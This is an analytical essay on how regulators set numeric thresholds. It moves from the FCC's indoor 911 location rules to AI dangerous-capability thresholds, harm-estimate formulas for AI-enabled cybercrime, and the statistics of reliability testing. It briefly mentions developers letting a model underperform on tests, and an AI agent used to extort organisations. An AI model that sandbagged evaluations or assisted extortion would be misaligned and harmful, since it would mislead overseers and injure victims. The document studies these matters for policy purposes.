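### Why the FCC did not require a floor number

APCO wanted carriers to report the caller's floor, but the FCC refused to require this because it found that nobody could do it reliably. The industry's standards body said no database matched heights to floors, and Apple said it knew of no source for the information. Floor heights and labels vary from building to building. Some buildings have no 13th floor, and others, including the FCC's headquarters, start from "Lobby" or "Main" instead of 1. The FCC required carriers to pass on a floor number only when they had reliable information about it.

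The agency also argued that a height could be more useful than a floor number. A floor can collapse in a fire, and a firefighter who has lost track of the floors can still compare the caller's height with a reading from a device on their gear. The International Association of Fire Fighters and the fire chiefs' association agreed that crews could act on a height. APCO replied that call centres had neither the money to convert heights into floor numbers nor the three-dimensional maps to display the heights.

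The FCC had better evidence than APCO on feasibility, because the companies that would have had to build a floor-number system said the underlying data did not exist, and APCO's counterexamples were untested. APCO was closer to the truth about usefulness, since the complaints the FCC listed in 2025 were largely the ones APCO had predicted. The firefighters' argument assumed that crews would carry equipment able to read the caller's height, which the rules could not ensure because they bound only the carriers.

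### What the benefit estimate can support

In 2014 the FCC estimated that better indoor location would save about 10,120 lives a year. It based this on a study of 73,706 emergency incidents in the Salt Lake City area in 2001, which found that an ambulance arriving one minute sooner reduced the share of patients who died within 90 days from 6 to 5 percent. A one-minute improvement would have saved 746 lives in the area in a year. The FCC extended the result to the whole country and valued each life at $9.1 million, a standard figure from the US Department of Transportation, for a total of about $92 billion a year. By 2019 the department had raised its figure, and the FCC put the total at $97 billion.

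The most important step in the estimate is extending the Salt Lake City result to the whole country. Saving 746 lives in 73,706 incidents is a rate of about 1 percent, which gives 10,120 lives for one million incidents. The estimate therefore in effect assumes that the rules would save a minute in a million emergencies a year, a modest share of about one in every 240 calls to 911. The more doubtful assumption is that these emergencies would be as deadly, and as sensitive to a minute's delay, as the ones in Salt Lake City.

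AT&T was the only commenter to reject the estimate. It argued that even if delays raise the death rate, faster responses would not necessarily lower it, and that mobile phones had already cut the time people take to call for help. It also objected to the $9.1 million figure because it measures what healthy people would pay to reduce a small risk, while the people the rules would save are already ill or injured.

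In its 2015 reply, the FCC relied on the case of sudden cardiac arrest, where patients ideally need treatment within three to five minutes. It said that the time people take to respond to an emergency depends on much more than having a phone nearby. On the value of a life, it adopted an argument from AARP, which represents older Americans, that the relevant moment is when a healthy person buys a phone, partly because they believe it will bring help in an emergency. It added that even on AT&T's view, the average subscriber would probably pay $291 a year, their share of the benefit, for the 23.7 extra days of life the study implied.

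The FCC's argument about the value of a life is sound, because the rules protect every phone user from a small risk. Its argument about response times is weaker, because cardiac arrest is unusually sensitive to delay and most 911 calls are about something else. For cardiac patients alone, the agency estimated that the rules would save at least 932 lives a year, a benefit worth almost $8.5 billion. It based this on a Pennsylvania study in which deaths within 48 hours fell by over 34 percent when location information arrived with the call. The estimate is less than a tenth of the main figure, but the evidence for it is much more direct.

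Researchers disagree about how much a minute of ambulance response time matters in general. *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?* (Wilde, 2013) uses Utah ambulance records and is probably the published version of the study the FCC used. Wilde noted that medical research does not generally find a link between response time and death, and explained that the severity of a case also affects how fast the ambulance comes. If crews hurry most for the sickest patients, fast responses will include many deaths and speed will seem not to help. So she used the distance from the nearest ambulance base, which affects response time but should have little to do with how ill the patient is, and found that response times significantly affected deaths.

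Other evidence makes it risky to apply the result to every call. *Response time effectiveness*, a 2002 study of one urban ambulance system, found that 0.51 percent of patients died when help arrived in under five minutes and 1.58 percent died when it took longer. It also found that further delay beyond five minutes made little difference. If that pattern is common, cutting a 12-minute response to 11 would save few people. Only 1.31 percent of patients in that study died, so lowering the death rate by a full percentage point would mean preventing three-quarters of the deaths, though the two studies may have counted deaths over different periods.

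Some findings support the FCC. In a study of car crashes reported by Medical Xpress (2019), a response five minutes slower was associated with 46 percent higher odds of death, although an outside doctor cautioned that the researchers could not account for every difference between ambulance services. However, Mills (2019), in *Prehospital time and mortality*, called knowledge of the subject insufficient.

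The FCC also had little evidence on costs. In 2015 it admitted that it had no dollar total for compliance. It argued that costs must be far below $92 billion because NextNav had recently raised $70 million to run its network, but the $70 million was only what investors put into one company. For height, the FCC multiplied NextNav's estimate of less than a penny per phone per month by 300 million phones to get a ceiling of $36 million a year.

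Even so, the comparison gives good support for having a rule. At $9.1 million a life, a height requirement that costs $36 million a year is worth it if it saves four people a year. The case for some height requirement might still hold even if the benefit estimate were a thousand times too high and the vendor's cost estimate several times too low.

The benefit estimate cannot show whether the limit should be 5, 3 or 2 metres. It assumes one minute saved whatever the limit, and it doesn't separate the benefit of horizontal improvements from that of vertical ones. In firefighters' trials in San Francisco in 2014, a height accurate to 3 metres cut search times by 4 to 17 minutes, but that was compared with having no height at all. The FCC rejected 5 metres because crews would have to search more floors. That is a good argument, but the FCC did not quantify it. Choosing between limits would require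 the search time at each one, which crews could measure by repeating the same searches with heights of different accuracy.

### The order of the steps

The FCC began by asking how large an error the people who would use the location could tolerate. In 2014 it proposed limits of 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, and it eventually adopted both. When carriers said that products were not good enough, the agency changed the percentages, the deadlines or the calls that counted, but kept the distances, so the limits still reflected what users of the location needed. If it had started from what carriers could already do, it would probably have ended up with a vertical limit of 5 metres, which is too large an error to identify the floor.

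The FCC then compared the need with test results from more than just the best product. One strong result showed that a limit was physically possible, and a second supplier meant that carriers would have a choice. When the FCC considered a tighter limit of 2 metres, it checked the places where the technology performed worst and where callers most needed it.

The evidence was too disputed to settle a number, so the FCC set a date for choosing one, called for a neutral test, required the carriers to propose a figure, and set a consequence if no figure emerged. It also kept the final decision for itself, which proved important because the carriers' first proposal followed the weaker of the two results. The delay left less than 17 months between the FCC's approval of the limit in November 2019 and the first deadline for meeting it.

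The FCC gave less attention to whether call-centre staff could use the heights in the form they would receive them. It could easily have checked this before 2019 by sending sample heights to a few ordinary call centres.

This approach requires someone who can say how much error is tolerable. Firefighters could do that from experience, and a hospital using diagnostic software probably can too. Nobody has comparable experience of how much help an AI model can safely give someone building a weapon, so a capability threshold has to be set on some other basis.

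## Deriving a number for a dangerous AI capability

Most AI companies have set their capability thresholds in words, by describing the abilities that worry them. Lawmakers have used the amount of computing that goes into training a model. A few researchers have tried to estimate the harm a model would add and derive a limit from that estimate.

### How the companies word their thresholds

OpenAI defined its High and Critical levels in April 2025 and still uses them in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). There, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions in September 2025 and added a new type of level, the tracked capability level, in some areas in April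 2026. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy also dates from April 2026. The table condenses the main wording that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected from the three companies.

| Ability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None since February 2026 |
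| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps, for example, expert teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
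| AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Double the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

Only the figures in the bottom row set a limit. OpenAI does quantify "severe harm", the outcome its thresholds are meant to prevent, as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like California's SB 53, this definition specifies the size of the disaster but not its probability.

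The companies also measure different things. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it would add, so a model can cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic's policy used to mention cyberattacks without setting a threshold, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and added safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, did better in the same simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues point out that this triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, because the policy no longer covered cyberattacks.

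Even an existing threshold can be hard to apply. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower weapons threshold. It also conceded that, read literally, the upper threshold describes significant help that "many models already" give. Anthropic said this reading did not reflect the risk the company had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text.

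Reviews of the wider industry found few numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 12 company policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the cyber thresholds of eight companies, only two of which include a figure. Meta's refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, would act if its model cut a malicious expert's costs for certain attacks at least tenfold, or if a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing had a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic's thresholds come closest to a complete specification, but they still give the probability in words instead of a number.

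### Counting training compute

Two laws classify models by the compute used to train them rather than by their abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with these laws, so the framework depends on their compute thresholds, but OpenAI's High and Critical levels are set independently of them.

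Counting operations has advantages. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. More computing generally produces a more capable model. A developer also can't lower the count by letting the model do badly on a test, which is a serious worry with any threshold based on test scores.

A compute threshold weakens over time because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better algorithms account for a factor of three in a ninefold gain. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A developer could then train a model as capable as today's regulated ones without being covered by the California law. Meanwhile, more models exceed each threshold, including many that have become unremarkable.

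Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as their main cyber test, models made up to 59 percent more progress when testers let them process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its training compute would lead one to expect.

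The EU law partly accounts for the limits of compute as a measure. A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it. Compute works best as an easy way to pick out the models worth testing. It is a poor threshold for danger, because it counts training operations, while danger depends on what a model can do and who can use it.

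### Attempts, successes and harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the danger directly. They compare expected harm, the average harm a type of attack would cause each year, in a world with the model and a world without it. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to nuclear engineering, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a catastrophic plant failure into smaller events and gave each a probability.

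The calculation covers a list of attack pathways, each a combination of attacker and type of crime:

Added harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the AI model and 0 the world without it, and Σ means adding up the results for all the pathways. The multiplier *s* reflects how openly the company releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public, less than 1 for restricted access, and more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

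For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 10 percent more attempts. It assumes that 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in six of ten tries. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

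The full calculation has ten pathways, which the table groups by the skill of the attacker.

| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled and semi-skilled criminals, at high volume | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled groups that break into large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attackers | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
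| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The $500 billion baseline comes from a separate 2026 study, which estimated global cybercrime damage from surveys of victims and spending on defence, and gave a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The division into pathways does not have this support, because the paper sets its ten rows to add up to $500 billion. The paper also assumes the figures for AI's contribution, apart from the success rate taken from the simulated attack.

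The next table shows how the added harm changes across the baseline's range and with the way the company releases the model.

| Release | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
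| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Each row rises tenfold from left to right because every pathway is assumed to scale with the baseline. The table therefore varies only one uncertain input, the baseline, and keeps the assumptions about AI fixed.

The authors compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in SB 53. The match is loose, since the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The totals for public release exceed $1 billion across the whole range. The baseline would have to be below about $7.4 billion to change this result, which is less than half the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Even if the authors had overstated AI's contribution tenfold, the central total would still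 be $6.8 billion.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of $1 billion. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, only a downloadable model at the top of the baseline's range would clearly qualify. The formula can't determine how much harm to accept, which is a political decision.

### Errors in both directions

Some of the assumptions make the total too high. It includes only what attackers gain from AI, although defenders use AI too, especially against the high-volume crimes that make up 73 percent of the total. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half of the added harm from those crimes, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

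The paper also gives two estimates of the chance that a skilled group completes an attack. The simulated attack gives 60 percent, and multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4 percent. The paper uses the higher figure without resolving the conflict. With the lower one, the total would be about $52 billion.

A larger omission makes the total too low. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts that AI brings about, which assumes that existing criminals would get no better. If the existing attackers in the first two rows of the earlier table also succeeded at the new rates, the total would rise by $96.5 billion a year to about $164 billion. The real effect probably lies between these totals, since some established criminals have little to gain from an AI model and others are quick to adopt new tools. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal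 with limited technical skill who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in 2025, so a baseline estimated in 2026 may already include some of the harm from AI.

The figure for vetted customers is the least secure. It assumes that screening leaves low-skilled criminals with 0.1 percent of the exposure they would have under public release, and state-level attackers with 9 percent. No audit supports either number. But the calculation can also be run backwards from a limit on harm. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, screening would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public release. An auditor could test a company's safeguards against that figure, but could not test a promise that they are "adequate".

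### The floor the authors propose

The estimate is less useful for deciding where to set a capability threshold. Under the same formula, a publicly released model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion a year. GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten tries, would add $55.9 billion, and Mythos Preview $67.9 billion. All three figures are far above $1 billion, so a regulator using only that limit would have to restrict even models that fail the test every time. The FCC's estimate of lives saved similarly justified having a height-accuracy limit but did not help choose between 3 metres and 5.

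Anterola and colleagues recognise this, and write that their floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They base it on the simulated attack, which takes 32 steps against a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a budget of 100 million tokens and with the number of attempts fixed in advance. No model had completed them all before 2026. The team preferred this threshold to a limit such as 5 percent because it marks a visible change in ability and nobody has to defend choosing 5 over 4 or 6.

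The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent. Acting on one success is still reasonable, since a model incapable of the attack would never complete it. The greater danger is missing a capable model. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only a 4 percent chance of failing 30. A rule of this kind should therefore set a minimum number of attempts, which the paper does not do.

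The paper also proposes higher floors for models that find software flaws by themselves and for models that break into hardened targets from start to finish, but it gives no figures for them. These higher floors now matter most because leading models passed the lowest one in April 2026.

### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, the same paper gives only the formula. For cybercrime, researchers can check each term against evidence such as victim surveys, breach reports and simulated attacks that testers can repeat. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the chance of success, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three terms, but they have no outcomes with which to correct their estimates.

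The available tests don't fill the gap. The paper describes an attack as six stages, some limited mainly by information and others by physical obstacles or hands-on skill. Leading models have reached the top of the scale on some tests of information, but the later stages have few tests or none. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole sequence, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. An earlier trial by the research institute RAND, in 2024, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without the models of the time.

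The paper describes the form of a future threshold but does not set a number. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. AI would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The gains would also have to come at the stages limited by physical obstacles and skill because, according to the paper, better information alone leaves the overall chance unchanged.

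That last condition does not follow from the paper's formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three stages with chances of 50, 50 and 1 percent, for an overall chance of 0.25 percent. If AI made the first two stages certain, the overall chance would rise to 1 percent, quadrupling the expected harm even though the hardest stage had not changed. The condition would hold only if attackers were already almost sure to get through the early stages. The hardest stage does limit the overall chance, which is reassuring as long as it stays hard, but the paper reports that automated laboratories and specialised design software are making such obstacles easier to overcome.

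### Timing the pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no attack pathway from which to calculate a threshold, since faster progress would make every other risk arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues instead looked for a limit that all three companies had already accepted in some form. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress for a year, which yields 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's Critical level is five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also yields 12 extra months of progress, at four per month. Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either threshold.

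The proposed common minimum is the fivefold version, meaning progress at least five times faster than the trend over at least three months. The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The rate is the difference between the scores of two of a company's models, divided by the time between the models. The trend has to come from a fixed period, because constantly updating it would include the acceleration in the trend and make it harder to detect.

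They tried the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Anthropic's leading model 134 days earlier had scored 145, so the company was gaining 43.6 points a year. It had earlier gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer rate is 2.7 times the older one, well short of the rule's threshold of five.

The proposed fivefold minimum misses smaller but sustained acceleration. Progress at 2.7 times the trend for a full year would clearly exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but would never trigger the fivefold rule. A company could work at four times its normal speed indefinitely, gaining three extra years of progress every year, and remain below the limit. The proposal's own arithmetic suggests a better rule: a limit of 12 months of extra progress, however long it takes to build up. By that count, Mythos Preview represented about seven extra months.

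Two other difficulties are harder to remove. The index cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips, though the paper argues that unusually fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its source. The index also lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. By the time a company crossed the threshold, it would already be using a more capable assistant to develop the next model.

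### The case for words

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is the best argument for thresholds without numbers. On 7 August, while testing was still under way, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached Critical. Under a rule that required a finished measurement, the company could have waited more than three weeks to act.

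A law that set a fixed score on ExploitBench, an AI benchmark of hacking ability, would also have been out of date within months. Astra scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Expert testers also found abilities that no existing score measured.

But the threshold in the same episode was vague. The Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI did not say how many it had counted or what result would have kept Astra below the line. It released the model two days after confirming the level, having judged its own safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. That judgement may have been correct, but nobody outside the company could have checked it against the threshold. Similarly, once models met the literal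 wording of Anthropic's upper weapons threshold, the company decided that the wording was wrong.

OpenAI has since moved towards a different kind of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured documentation before any large new training run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case can include evidence that no single score captures, but reviewers still need to know how much risk is acceptable.

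A worded threshold lets a company act on suspicion, while a numeric floor for a specified test requires it to act once a result reaches that floor. Anterola and colleagues take a similar view, following a 2024 proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung that estimates of harm should help set capability thresholds but not directly determine releases.

### Bayesian networks

In their cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues agree that thresholds should be quantitative but want to calculate them differently, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, such as a model's skill, the attacker's resources and the chance that an attack succeeds. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that lead to it, and new evidence changes the estimates throughout the network.

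An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose experts think it equally likely that a model does or doesn't give attackers real help. An attack succeeds 10 percent of the time with that help and 5 percent without it, so the estimated chance of success is 7.5 percent. The model then passes a test that models giving real help pass 80 percent of the time and other models pass 20 percent of the time. The probability that it gives real help rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the estimated chance of success rises to 9 percent. In the pathway formula, by contrast, Anterola and colleagues entered the test result directly as the attacker's success rate, as if a simulated network were a real one.

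A network can also represent crimes that depend on each other. When criminals use what they stole in one attack to carry out the next, adding up the pathways separately can count the same harm twice. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a mature version of their model should use a causal graph, so the two approaches are more similar than they first appear.

But a network needs many more probabilities, and most have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues warn in the workshop paper that well-calibrated estimates are hard to obtain and that large networks are hard to compute. The cyber paper applies the method to phishing, a common crime with plenty of data, and does not propose a definitive threshold. For biological weapons, a network would need the same unobserved numbers as the formula. It could show which of them matter most and where the experts disagree,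 but the threshold would still depend on the experts' judgement.

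## Setting and proving a reliability threshold

Testers can count how often a diagnostic tool or a software agent fails, which nobody can do with biological attacks, so a reliability threshold can be based on observed results. The regulator has to choose a required success rate and decide how much testing is enough to prove it.

### Choosing the rate

One way to set a reliability threshold is to work back from the amount of harm that is acceptable. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, so worse failures have to be rarer. Suppose a hospital group uses software to check 2 million prescriptions a year. One in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and pharmacists catch half of the errors the software misses. If the group will accept ten harmful errors a year, the software may miss 20 of the 2,000 dangerous prescriptions, so it has to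 catch 99 percent.

The formula Anterola and colleagues proposed for cybercrime works the same way when a regulator starts from a limit on harm. The drawback is that someone has to publicly endorse the limit of ten harmful errors, or a dollar limit on cybercrime.

A regulator can require a system to do at least as well as people do now instead of setting a number. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that will make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should say. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or drowsy.

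The difficult part is choosing which humans to compare AI with. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met, on any task, the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a rule requiring AI to be "as good as a human", without specifying which human, could have passed or failed them on that task.

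The baseline can also be an existing system, as in Anthropic's floor for its weapons classifiers, but then the rule carries over any weaknesses of that system.

The remaining option is to require what the best product achieves. The EU's 2025 code of practice comes close to this with its "state of the art" wording. Somebody has already met such a standard, so companies can't easily call it impossible, and it rises as products improve. But it isn't based on what users need, so a bad product can pass if nothing better exists. And if one company is far ahead, as NextNav was in measuring height, the rule gives that company the market.

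The threshold should usually come from the harm calculation, because it is the only one of these methods that considers the consequences of failure. The existing baseline is a useful minimum, since replacing people with something worse needs a special justification. The best product's results help a regulator decide how soon it can require that threshold.

### How many passes prove a rate

If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes all *n* trials with probability *p*ⁿ. A system that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 4.4 percent chance of passing 14 out of 14, because 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044. Anything less reliable has a smaller chance. Passing all 14 therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the system succeeds at least 80 percent of the time.

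To find the number of trials for any other threshold, a tester solves *p*ⁿ = 0.05 and rounds up:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p*

For high thresholds, the tester can estimate how many passes in a row are needed by dividing 3 by the failure rate the rule allows. A threshold of 99 percent allows one failure in 100, so the tester needs about 300 passes (299, to be exact). A threshold of 99.9 percent requires 2,995, and each further nine again requires about ten times as many.

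The confidence figure describes the test, not the product. It means that a system at or below the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If 100 companies submit products that all fall just short, about five will wrongly pass.

Testing alone becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Proving the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours this way would take about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, so aircraft engineers combine component tests with analysis of how failures could coincide. Self-driving cars present a similar problem. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better.

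Only relevant cases count as trials, so the prescription software has to be tested on 299 dangerous prescriptions. A tester who drew prescriptions at random would need about 299,000 to find that many, so the tester would have to collect known errors or plant them, and then show that they resemble the errors doctors make.

### Allowing some failures

A test that demands a perfect run is hard on good products. A system that truly succeeds 99.5 percent of the time has half the failures that a 99 percent threshold allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 out of 299. The remedy is a longer test that tolerates a few failures. For up to *k* failures, the tester adds up the chances that a system exactly at the threshold would have no failures, one failure and so on up to *k*, and looks for the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 5 percent:

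Σ C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ × *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *n* trials fail. The table gives the number of trials needed for several thresholds.

| Threshold | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
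| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

All three columns protect the public equally well, but they differ in how likely a good product is to pass. A system with a true rate of 99.9 percent has a 74 percent chance of passing the 99 percent test with 299 trials, and a 97 percent chance with 628 trials and two failures allowed. Developers of good products should prefer the longer test if they can afford it.

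A rule also has to specify whether a system must only reach the required rate in testing or must prove that its true rate is at least that high. The FCC's 80 percent for height is a rate that a product must reach in the test bed. A system that succeeds in exactly 80 of 100 tests has shown only that its true rate is probably above about 72 percent. To prove 80 percent with 100 tests, it would need 87 successes. In its clinical trial, the eye-disease software IDx-DR detected 87.2 percent of the patients it was meant to catch, above the 85 percent target. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the trial did not rule out a true rate below the target.

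Repeated attempts at the whole test undo the protection. If a company submits ten slightly different versions of a product, all with a true rate of 80 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one passes 14 out of 14. The regulator needs to know about every attempt, including failed ones.

A pass also applies only to the version tested, used in the same way as in the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a 99.9 percent threshold, that could mean another 2,995 trials after each significant update.

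### Why repeated tasks are weak evidence

All these numbers assume independent trials, and AI tests often break that assumption. Running a model on the same task many times is much easier than writing new tasks, so testers are tempted to reach 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each.

Counting repeated runs of one task as separate tests can be misleading, as METR's tests of GPT-5 show. METR runs each of its software tasks six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had an overall success rate of about 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its runs of each mixed task, a tester learns about as much about the overall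 rate from six runs of one task as from 1.4 runs of different tasks.

The error is larger at high thresholds. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of task in every 100 and never fails on the others. Its true success rate across all tasks is 99 percent. If it is tested once on each of 300 different kinds of task, it has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. If it is tested ten times on each of 30 kinds, it has a 74 percent chance, because it gets a perfect score whenever the 30 don't include a kind it fails on.

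Similar tasks cause the same problem to a lesser degree, because a hundred questions written from one template may all depend on the same skill. The safest practice is to count independent kinds of task and to use repeated runs separately, to check whether the model gives the same answer each time.

Clustered errors also change the harm calculation. Pharmacists in different hospitals make different mistakes on different days, but if every hospital runs the same version of the checking software, they may all miss the same dangerous drug combination until somebody notices. The software's average error rate could match the pharmacists' even if its worst month was far worse.

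### Elementary questions and consistent answers

In November 2026, a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to measure consistency. It has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. Most people find the questions easy; one example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team tested 18 models.

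The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, which implies an error on about one question in 33. Under the strictest score, a model passed a family only if it answered all four versions correctly on all four runs, for 16 correct answers. The same five models passed 85.8 percent of families on average, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent, which implies that they are unreliable on about one kind of elementary task in seven.

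The two scores also confirm that errors cluster. A model with a 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time if its errors were independent. The actual figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated in particular families. People whose work falls within those families will see many failures, while others may never see one.

Kelly and colleagues also scored models on whether they could solve every question in a family at least once in four tries. Across 12 representative models, including smaller and cheaper ones, this score never fell below 98.5 percent, while the strict score fell as low as 18.6 percent. Many AI benchmarks give credit for a single success. That suits a capability threshold, where one successful attack matters, but it can make a model that often fails look almost perfectly reliable.

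Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. A regulator approving software that reads gauges from photographs would want the score for images alone, just as callers in tower blocks needed the score for indoor calls.

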